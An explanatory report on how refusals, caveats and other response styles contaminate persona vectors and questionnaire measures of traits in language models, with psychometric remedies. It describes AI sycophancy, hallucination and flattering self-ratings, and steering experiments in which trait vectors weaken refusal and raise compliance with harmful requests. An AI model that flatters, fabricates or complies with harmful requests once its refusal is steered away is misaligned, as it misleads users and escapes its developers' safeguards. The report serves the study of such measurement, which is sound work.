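# Separating character traits from safety-trained response styles in language models

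## What are contrast pairs, traits and response styles?

Researchers often want to measure a language model's character traits, such as sycophancy or callousness. Most of their methods compare responses that show a trait with responses that do not, and name the difference after the trait. But the two sets of responses can also differ in other ways. If one set contains more refusals or caveats, a score built from the comparison will partly reflect that difference as well as the trait.

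Suppose a researcher instructs a model to be callous and asks it what to say to a friend who has just lost a job. The model declines, saying it would rather not be dismissive of someone in distress. She then instructs the same model to be kind, repeats the question and gets warm advice. She subtracts one result from the other and labels the difference "callousness". But the first response contains nothing callous, and the two differ mainly because one is a refusal and the other an answer.

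The case is invented, but two papers from 2026 describe similar ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses callous and supportive as one of its four opposed pairs of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had a more extreme version of the problem with the trait "evil". The model they used, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil examples when its instructions contained that word, which left them with no examples for one side of the comparison.

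In this report, a trait is a disposition that should show across many situations and methods of measurement. A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of which trait a question concerns. A contrast pair consists of two prompts or responses that should differ only in whether the target trait is present, and the callous and kind responses above fail that condition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models and that researchers use the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". In practice, the paper defines a trait through a written description and a rubric for scoring it.

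### Activations and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 2 7B, a much-studied open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds its output to a running list called the residual stream. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two points gives a direction in that space.

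The standard recipe for finding a trait's direction is the difference of means. One takes the activations at a chosen layer for a set of examples with the trait, averages them, and subtracts the average for a set without it:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ a⁻

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations of single examples on the two sides, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples on each side. Steering replaces each activation x with x + αv while the model generates text, and leaves the trained weights unchanged. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives both formulas in this form. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

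The older version of the recipe uses multiple-choice questions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran a model twice on each question, once with the letter of the trait-showing answer appended and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the letter and averaged the differences over a set of questions. They reasoned that, because the two prompts differed by only one letter, everything else would cancel out.

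That reasoning covers whatever the two sides share, but not anything that regularly accompanies the trait-showing answer. In one of their questions, on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change), the model is told that its makers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents. The corrigible answer begins with "Yes". If most questions in a set were like this, the vector would mix corrigibility with a readiness to say yes, and adding more questions of the same kind would not separate them.

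The method's effect varied by behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, while adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the probability of the sycophantic answer (0.63 before, 0.60 after). Panickssery and colleagues also steered refusal, one of their seven behaviours, and its probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A response style can therefore have its own steering vector, which is one reason to worry that the vector for another behaviour may partly contain it.

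*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reran the method on four models of seven to eight billion parameters, this time limiting how much accuracy the models could lose on general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their effect and their accuracy on fresh data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Effects on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free text.

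### The persona-vector pipeline

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the comparison and applied it to free text. They called the result a persona vector. Anthropic's account of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes it as a pattern of activity in the network that controls a character trait. The method needs only the trait's name and a short description as input.

A strong language model writes the rest of the material. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused the pipeline, lists five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector and half to test it.

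*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gives examples of these system prompts and questions for the trait of empathy. One prompt tells the model to show deep understanding and genuine care. The opposing prompt tells it to be detached and to dismiss the person's emotional state "as irrelevant", which is close to an order to be callous. A typical question describes a close friend who has unexpectedly lost a job and asks how the model would support them.

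The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Twenty questions under five phrasings of the instruction give 100 responses for each kind of prompt, the number that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. A judge model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues report that Chen's team checked this judge against human ratings.

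Karny and colleagues then filtered the responses, keeping those from the trait side that scored above 50 and those from the other side that scored below 50. Other papers that use the pipeline vary this rule. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) drops both responses in a pair if either fails its threshold, and *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50.

The filter removes the crudest form of the opening case, a flat refusal to be callous, because it would score low for callousness. A callous reply full of apologies might well score 60 and stay in. Discarding refusals also changes which questions remain, because a model refuses some questions more readily than others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) documents this in replications of classic psychology experiments with language models, where selective refusal reduced the samples more in some conditions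 than in others.

For each surviving response, the researchers average the activations over all its tokens. They then average over the responses on each side and subtract one average from the other. This gives one candidate vector per layer, and Chen's team kept the one from the layer where steering worked best. Later papers often choose the layer by a rule of thumb instead. *Persona Matters* uses a layer at about half the model's depth, and *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28.

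The vectors change the model's behaviour. With a vector for "outgoing", Feng and colleagues saw the judge's score rise from 45 without steering to 85 at α = 1 and 98 at α = 2, and fall to 23 at α = −1. A vector for "self-interested" had a much smaller effect, raising the score from 8 to 21 at α = 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, add caution and behave as a helpful assistant. The effect would also be small if the responses used to build the vector had contained little self-interest.

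Chen's team worked with two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up false information). They also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used the vectors to monitor the models, since how strongly a vector activated before a response indicated which character the response would show. To prevent unwanted traits, they added a trait's vector during further training, which reduced the pressure on the model to acquire that trait from bad data. They also used the vectors to flag training examples likely to shift a model's character.

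All of these uses assume that the vector tracks the trait it is named after, which can be hard to verify. Anthropic found that some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, although a judge model had not flagged them. The vector may have picked up a subtle form of sycophancy. It may also respond partly to compliance, since many models decline such requests. Training on the examples that activated the vector most made models more sycophantic, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

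### Questionnaires and the Big Five

The other main instrument is the rating-scale questionnaire, which comes from personality psychology. It needs no access to activations, so researchers can also use it on commercial models. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a typical wording, in which researchers present a characteristic that "may or may not apply to you" and ask for a single number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

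Such questionnaires usually measure the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists use to describe how people differ. They are openness (inventive or set in one's ways), conscientiousness (dependable or careless), extraversion (outgoing or solitary), agreeableness (compassionate or self-interested) and neuroticism (nervous or calm). *FATE-5* (2026) lists the common inventories, which range from a ten-item form to long questionnaires with separate scales for narrower facets of each trait. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain questionnaire used repeatedly in work on language models, which has 300 statements, 60 per trait.

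Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed statement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, so a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4. The two statements resemble a contrast pair with numerical answers, because an anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

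### Refusing, hedging, agreeing and looking good

Psychologists have long known that answers to such items reflect more than the trait. The psychometric study *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* defines response styles as systematic tendencies to prefer or avoid certain answer categories, such as agreement, the extremes or the midpoint. It cites evidence that these tendencies are stable over time and consistent across questionnaires. That stability makes them easy to mistake for traits. For language models, the term has to be extended to free text, which has no answer categories. Four styles matter most for these models.

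Refusal means declining all or part of a request. For example, a user asks for a cruel line of dialogue for a villain in a play, and the model replies that it cannot write hurtful content. Whether a model refuses can depend on factors other than how harmful the request is. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, which are refusals of requests that deserved an answer. It found that the choice of model mattered most, but that the task and the social group named as a persona in the prompt also had an effect.

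Hedging means adding caveats, disclaimers or expressions of uncertainty. Suppose a user asks which of two job offers to take, and one is plainly better. A hedging model gives a recommendation, but also writes that much depends on personal circumstances and suggests a career adviser. A judge rating the reply for assertiveness or warmth will score the caveat and the referral along with the recommendation.

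Acquiescence means agreeing with a statement, or answering yes, regardless of content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gives the example that people may respond differently to "Is the weather good?" than to "Is the weather good or bad?", because the first wording makes a yes more likely. But the language models Braun tested leaned towards "no" in English, in most cases even where "no" meant agreement.

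Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes the best impression instead of the accurate one. Psychologists detect it with statements that hardly anyone could honestly endorse. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces*, a study of human raters, used a short scale with items such as "I never cover up my mistakes". Someone who rates many such statements as fully true is probably trying to make a good impression. A language model's self-rating of 5 out of 5 for honesty may likewise reflect socially desirable responding.

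Safety training encourages the first two styles directly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn a model that can imitate many characters into one, the helpful and harmless Assistant. They train it on curated conversations, then reward responses that people prefer or that best follow a written set of principles. When a request is dangerous, the preferred response is a refusal or a careful answer with warnings. The model learns this habit from examples and may also apply it to harmless requests. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) cites earlier findings that heavily aligned models can become "verbose, evasive", and reports that safety alignment makes models worse at playing villains.

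Refusals and caveats also occur unevenly across the two sides of a contrast pair. Unlike an instruction to be kind, an instruction to be callous resembles the requests that safety training teaches a model to resist. Subtraction would remove the refusals and caveats only if they occurred equally often on both sides.

### A score as a sum

The simplest way to express the problem is as a sum:

score = trait + response style + noise

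Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a version of it for questionnaires. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's true level of the trait, b the respondent's lean towards high or low numbers, and ε the random error on one item. Let k be +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The answer x is then

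x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The keying k multiplies the trait but does not affect b. For example, suppose a model has a true neuroticism of 4 on a five-point scale and a lean of +0.5 towards agreeing. Ignoring noise, it averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Reverse-scoring the 2.5 gives 3.5, and the mean of 4.5 and 3.5 is the correct 4. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give 4.5, and adding more of them would reduce the noise but not the bias. Psychologists extend the same idea to differences between respondents, which they divide into trait variance and method variance.

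The same sum applies to steering vectors, with vectors in place of numbers. The difference of means is the trait difference between the two sides, plus the style difference, plus noise. Suppose that 30% of the responses on the callous side contain a partial refusal, against 2% on the kind side, and that a partial refusal shifts a response's average activation by a vector r. The "callousness" vector then includes 0.28r from refusals. Using a thousand responses per side instead of a hundred reduces the noise but doesn't remove the 0.28r.

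The counterpart of a reverse-keyed item would be a set of pairs in which the callous side answers freely and the kind side refuses, but the standard pipeline has no step for collecting such pairs. The sum also treats trait and style as separate quantities. That is reasonable for neuroticism and a tendency to choose high numbers, but harder to defend for callousness, because declining to help someone in distress may itself be callous.

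## How do refusals and hedges get into a persona vector?

A persona vector contains whatever differs on average between its two sets of responses. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) make the same point about refusal directions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. The datasets also differ in topic and wording, so the direction may include those differences. When Itai and colleagues used pairs of requests that shared a template, the resulting directions changed the behaviour of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, more strongly than directions from unmatched datasets did.

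Refusals and hedges can enter a persona vector in three ways. The model may refuse to play the trait-showing side. The responses on the trait-free side may be full of caveats or moral advice. The judge's filter may keep an unrepresentative sample of the model's original responses.

### Refusals on the trait-showing side

An instruction to be unpleasant can lead a model to refuse, but even an ordinary persona can change how often it refuses. According to *Persistent Personas* (2025), models with an assigned persona were initially more likely than models without one to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. The two sides of a contrast pair give the model different personas, so there is little reason to expect equal refusal rates.

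A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Let t be the shift in average activation from an ordinary answer to one that shows the trait, and let r be the shift from an ordinary answer to a refusal. Assume that the two shifts are equally long and perpendicular, so that moving along one causes no movement along the other. The model refuses 40% of the questions on the trait side and shows the trait in the other 60%. Every response on the other side is an ordinary answer. Without a filter, the vector is

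v = 0.6t + 0.4r

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine similarity between v and t is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.83, and between v and refusal it is 0.55, so the trait is still the larger component of v.

The refusal part grows with the steering strength. At α = 2.5, the vector adds 1.5t and 1.0r, and 1.0r is the entire shift from an ordinary answer to a refusal. If the model then refused, a judge would score it low on the trait, and a researcher might conclude that the model resists the trait.

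The result also depends on the assumption of equal lengths. If a refusal moved the activations twice as far as the trait did, the same 40% would reduce the cosine to 0.60. Using a single direction r is also a simplification. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) combined up to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but even five did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. A persona vector could therefore have a low cosine with one known refusal direction and still contain other refusal directions.

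### When the model supplies no examples

Zeng and colleagues applied the pipeline to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits concern clinicians, eight concern teachers of young children, nine concern AI agents, and the other 19 are general traits, including evil, sycophancy and the Big Five. For each trait, they measured a baseline score from 0 to 100 without steering, and the average gain in that score at a steering strength of 2.5. They used these two numbers to assign one of three labels.

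| Label | Baseline score | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector | 1 | 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 52 because they leave out "evil", for which the model refused to supply any trait-side examples. The models differed most on the 19 general traits. Qwen3-8B had 16 steerable traits and no intractable ones, while gpt-oss-20b had seven steerable traits and four intractable ones besides "evil".

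The labels are rough. Moving the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75 changed none of them, but moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed up to ten per model. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested, so it scored its own responses. However, Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits, using responses from a third model, and found similar patterns.

With no evil examples, n₊ in the difference of means is zero and the formula is undefined. The label "intractable" doesn't distinguish a missing vector from one that has no effect. It also covers traits that a test with a single question and answer fails to bring out. Zeng and colleagues also propose a screening test that needs less computation and labels a trait intractable as soon as the model refuses to produce examples, without any steering.

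"Intractable" therefore describes the outcome of one procedure on one model. It does not show whether the model represents the trait internally, or how readily the model would act on it. Zeng and colleagues likewise conclude that the standard procedure can fail on a trait that the model has. The "evil" result is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b refuses a certain kind of instruction, which is part of its response style.

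An empty set of examples stops the calculation, but partial refusal is harder to notice because the formula still produces a vector. Suppose that a clean vector would raise a trait's score by 15 points, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of t in the vector. If 40% of the trait-side responses were refusals and no filter removed them, the gain would fall to 9 points, and the added refusals would reduce it further. The trait would then be classed as intractable instead of steerable, even though the model was the same.

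### Caveats and advice on the trait-free side

The trait-free side is rarely neutral, because the pipeline prompts the model to show the opposite of the trait. Zeng and colleagues describe both ends of each trait in their inventory. At the low end of "evil", the model "declines harmful framings and prioritizes user safety". At the low end of "hallucinating", it expresses uncertainty and abstains when it lacks evidence, and at the low end of "assertive" it "overuses caveats". A model that follows these descriptions will refuse and hedge on the trait-free side, and this caution enters the vector whether or not one counts it as part of the trait.

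Returning to the example, suppose that the filter has removed every refusal from the trait side, but that 30% of the responses on the other side are refusals. They pass the filter because they score low for the trait. The vector is now

v = t − 0.3r

Adding this vector makes the model less likely to refuse as well as more likely to show the trait, even though the vector's cosine with the trait is 0.96. At α = 3, it subtracts 0.9r, nearly the whole shift from an ordinary answer to a refusal. The steered model might then comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and a judge scoring it for "evil" could mistake the compliance for malice.

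Filtering can even make the direction less accurate, because it removes refusals only from the trait side. Suppose 40% of the responses on the trait side and 30% on the other side were refusals. Most of the refusals would cancel, and the unfiltered vector would be 0.6t + 0.1r, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the trait. Filtering would restore the trait to full strength but leave the other side's refusals uncancelled, which lowers the cosine to 0.96.

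Moral advice may have its own direction. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) wanted models to explain their refusals and suggest safe alternatives. They instructed a model to respond to the same harmful requests with either a bare refusal or a refusal plus a reason and an alternative, and computed the difference. Refusal should have cancelled because both responses refused, but Kwon and colleagues expected some to remain, so they subtracted the resulting vector's component along the refusal direction.

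Trait vectors overlap with refusal in practice. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, chosen because none is explicitly about refusal. They measured each vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction, and how much steering with the vector changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. In the setting with the clearest effect, the correlation between the two measures was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, but 0.15 in the smallest, which has three billion parameters. The sycophancy vector pointed away from refusal, and steering with it generally made models more compliant.

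That overlap cannot have come from refusals in the responses, however, because Li and colleagues used the older multiple-choice method, in which the model doesn't write any responses. The sycophancy vector may overlap because sycophantic answers tend to go along with the user. Removing refusals from the responses might therefore leave some of the overlap in place.

### What the filter leaves behind

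Filtering out refusals can add a difference in topic to the vector. Suppose that 12 of 20 questions are about minor matters, such as a bad haircut, and 8 are about serious ones, such as a bereavement. The model gives callous answers to the minor questions and refuses to do so for the serious ones. After filtering, the trait side contains no serious questions, but they still make up 40% of the other side. The vector then includes 0.4 times the difference between the minor and serious topics.

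If either response to a question fails, dropping both balances the topics, but the vector then comes entirely from examples of mild callousness. It may work poorly in serious situations, which are usually the ones that matter for safety.

The choice of judge also affects which responses remain. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B rescore 192,000 responses that GPT-4.1-mini had already scored. The two judges ranked groups of responses in nearly the same order, but Llama's average score for a group was typically about 8 points higher, and the gap reached 32 points for some groups with middling scores. With a fixed cut-off of 50, one judge might keep a half-hearted callous reply that the other discards, so the same responses could yield two different vectors.

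### Preventative steering with a hallucination vector

An audit of preventative steering gives behavioural evidence that a persona vector can affect refusal more than it affects its own trait. In preventative steering, the training-time use of persona vectors mentioned earlier, researchers add a trait's vector while they fine-tune a model (train it further) on data that would teach it the trait, then remove the vector before using the model.

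Grant and colleagues trained a model on data full of malicious advice and measured how the added vector affects the training signal. Training normally pushed the model's activations further in the direction of the "evil" vector. Adding the vector at a strength of 2 reversed that push, and the model scored 33 out of 100 for evil after training, compared with 92 without the vector.

Preventative steering attracted interest because it seemed to have few side effects. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training undid the increase but lowered the model's accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79%, and the model kept its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Chen and Arditi did not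 measure refusal.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where attack success is the percentage of requests that get a harmful response.

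| Model | Attack success with hallucination vector, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Attack success with sycophancy vector, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3 | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0 | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector restored refusal much more than it prevented hallucination. Most of the change in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96 on all three models. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths in any series, so a researcher who checked only general ability would have missed the effect.

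A vector like t − 0.3r could explain this. When asked about an invented person or paper, a model that doesn't hallucinate will often say it doesn't know, which is a kind of refusal. A hallucination vector would therefore point partly away from refusal. Adding it during training would make the model hallucinate more and refuse less, so the weights would not need to learn either change. Once the researchers removed the vector, the model would refuse again.

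This explanation requires "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" to share a direction, and the evidence on that is mixed. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set covers one topic and contains a question the model can't answer, a request it shouldn't answer, and an acceptable version of each. In three models and a retrained version of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

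Itai and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 between the two refusal directions in Qwen3-4B. They used different topics for the two kinds of refusal and took the directions from different layers, which may account for part of the gap. Steering one kind of refusal still affected the other. In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model initially did not recall any such character, but after they subtracted the safety-refusal direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

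Tang and colleagues point to the training data as another factor. Without steering, attacks succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on models fine-tuned on the hallucination data, but 8% to 48% of the time on models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data had apparently removed much of the models' tendency to refuse. Preventative steering may mainly have prevented this loss, and might have much less effect on a model that still refuses normally.

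Steering could have restored refusal even if the vector contained none. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious responses written entirely in capital letters. Without steering, the model wrote 98.5% of its letters as capitals. With the "evil" vector at a strength of 3, it wrote only 11.5% that way, so the vector had blocked a harmless habit that accompanied the trait in the data. Loss of refusal might be another such habit. However, the score for evil also fell in that experiment, from 93 to 18, whereas Tang and colleagues saw refusal return while hallucination stayed high. They did not report how closely their vectors matched a refusal direction, which would help decide between the explanations.

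The audit has other limits. Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals. On Llama, attack success fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%. On the unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, compliance levelled off at about 25–30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% for the larger one, so the vector did not restore refusal of every kind of request. Tang and colleagues tested only unsafe requests, and the same models may have become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

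The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, attack success rose slightly on HarmBench, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change overall, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each setting was run only once, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. Because the results differ between benchmarks, a researcher could also reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

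### Hedging and response length

Published tests of whether hedging or length contaminates persona vectors are hard to find, but both could easily do so when the pipeline averages activations over a response's tokens. Suppose a typical reply in the kind set has 200 tokens, of which 60 are caveats, including suggestions to seek professional help. Caveats then make up 30% of that reply's average. If the callous replies contain no caveats, the callous-minus-kind vector includes −0.3h, where h is the shift in average activation from ordinary text to caveats.

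Reply length can affect the vector even when neither side hedges. The first ten tokens make up a quarter of a 40-token reply but only 5% of a 200-token one. Typical opening material, such as a greeting or a restatement of the question, therefore has more weight on the side with shorter replies. Apathy is especially prone to this problem because Zeng and colleagues define it partly as minimal effort, which tends to produce short replies.

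*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) computed a steering vector from answers in which a model had high or low confidence, and used GPT-4o-mini to confirm that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably". Hedging in the answers therefore could not explain the vector. This check was practical because most answers were only a few tokens long. Typical persona-vector datasets contain long replies to requests for advice, and few of those may pass it.

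The closest thing to a test of length is a fine-tuning experiment. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a Qwen model to write shorter, plainer replies in Korean, and the median reply fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The training data did not target caution, but the model became about 22 percentage points less likely to volunteer standard warnings in financial guidance, such as that investors may lose the money they invest.

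Han then assigned the original and retrained models the same reply lengths. At 400 characters or more, the gap in warnings shrank to 3–5 points, and at 200 or fewer it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent loss of caution therefore came from shorter replies. A callousness vector extracted from short replies might reduce warnings in the same way, without making the model more callous. Han could not confirm which version of the model had produced each set of financial replies, so the figures need replication.

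Han also tried to separate the effect of hedging from that of length, using questions about social groups that give too little information for an answer. Training on the short replies made the model 0.8 points more likely on average to answer anyway, while training on the original long replies to the same prompts made it 1.5 points less likely. Han also tried training on short replies that kept their hedges, but the results varied too much over three runs for Han to tell which feature of the replies was responsible.

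Hedging can also distort the judge's scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025) had language models rate answers to job-interview questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a low score of 1 to a candidate who would "try to take it constructively" when receiving feedback, although the researchers considered the substance sound. The larger Llama-3.3-70B gave similar answers a 2. The models' stated reasons were that the answers lacked detail or were too general, so tentative wording may be only part of the cause. But if a judge in the persona-vector pipeline shared this bias, it would score hedged replies lower on traits such as assertiveness or charisma. A cut-off at 50 could then separate confident from tentative wording, even when the replies gave the same advice.

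## How do psychologists separate trait from method?

A judge model that scores tentative replies too low resembles a human rater whose overall impression of a person affects every rating. Psychologists call this influence the halo effect. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected it in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices had a correlation of 0.63. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) The figure seemed too high, but Thorndike had only common sense to judge it by, and intelligent teachers might really have better voices.

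Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both produce systematic differences between scores. If two traits correlate highly on one questionnaire, the traits may be related, or the questionnaire may be affecting both scores. Measuring the same traits by a second method helps to tell which.

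### Four kinds of correlation

A multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlations between all the measures in a study. The two measures in each correlation can share a trait, a method, both or neither. The values below come from an invented matrix that Campbell and Fiske used as an illustration.

| Trait | Method | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | 0.89 |
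| Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | 0.57 |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | 0.51 |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.22 |

They set four criteria for a good measure:

1. Its correlation with a different measure of the same trait should be clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than its correlations with other traits measured by other methods.
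3. It should also be higher than its correlations with other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another, whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, or agreement between different measures of one trait. The other three test discriminant validity, or separation between measures of different traits. The measure in the table narrowly passes the third criterion, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.51. Elsewhere in the same matrix, two traits measured by one method correlate at 0.68, so the third criterion fails. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences.

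The published data they collected supported that view. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The same problem appeared in an experiment on rats. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, which was about as high as each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. Hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by the rats' willingness to cross an obstruction.

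### A worked matrix for sycophancy and caution

The same calculation works for language models. Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy and caution in a large number of models, using a questionnaire, behaviour rated by a judge, and an activation reading (how far each model's activations lie along the trait's persona vector). All the numbers here are invented. In every measure, the trait accounts for 30% of the variance, the method for 50% and random error for 20%. With all scores standardised to a variance of 1,

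score = √0.30 × trait + √0.50 × method + √0.20 × error

Trait, method and error are unrelated to one another, so the correlation between two different measures is

r = 0.30 × (correlation between their traits) + 0.50 × (correlation between their methods)

A trait or a method correlates 1 with itself. If the two traits are unrelated and the three methods are unrelated, the matrix is as follows, with reliabilities in brackets.

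| | Quest., syc. | Quest., caution | Behav., syc. | Behav., caution | Activ., syc. | Activ., caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, sycophancy | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire, caution | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Behaviour, sycophancy | 0.30 | 0 | (0.80) | | | |
| Behaviour, caution | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Activation, sycophancy | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | (0.80) | |
| Activation, caution | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

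The measures pass the first two criteria, since the correlation of 0.30 between different methods measuring the same trait is above zero and above the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They fail the third because sycophancy and caution correlate more strongly within each method, at 0.50. The fourth compares patterns of correlations between traits. It needs at least three traits, since two have only one correlation between them. The reliabilities of 0.80 would look acceptable in a published paper, although most of that stable variance comes from the method.

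Now suppose the traits themselves correlate 0.2. Measures of sycophancy and caution then correlate 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.56 within a method and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 across methods, while measures of the same trait by different methods still correlate 0.30. The measures fail the third criterion by more than before. A researcher who saw only the questionnaire's 0.56 might report that sycophantic models are also markedly cautious.

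The calculation assumes that a method shifts both scores in the same direction, as a habit of agreeing would if agreeing with an item always raised the score. A habit of giving flattering answers would instead lower the sycophancy score and raise the caution score. If the traits were unrelated, the correlation within the questionnaire would then be −0.50. The comparison therefore depends on the size of the correlations, not their sign.

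### Methods that share a bias

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to be as different as possible, because a bias shared by two methods can raise the correlation between them for reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose some language models more readily deny having bad qualities than others, both in questionnaires and in conversation, so that the method parts of these two measures correlate 0.4. The questionnaire and the behaviour ratings would then correlate 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50 for sycophancy, while each would still correlate 0.30 with the activation reading.

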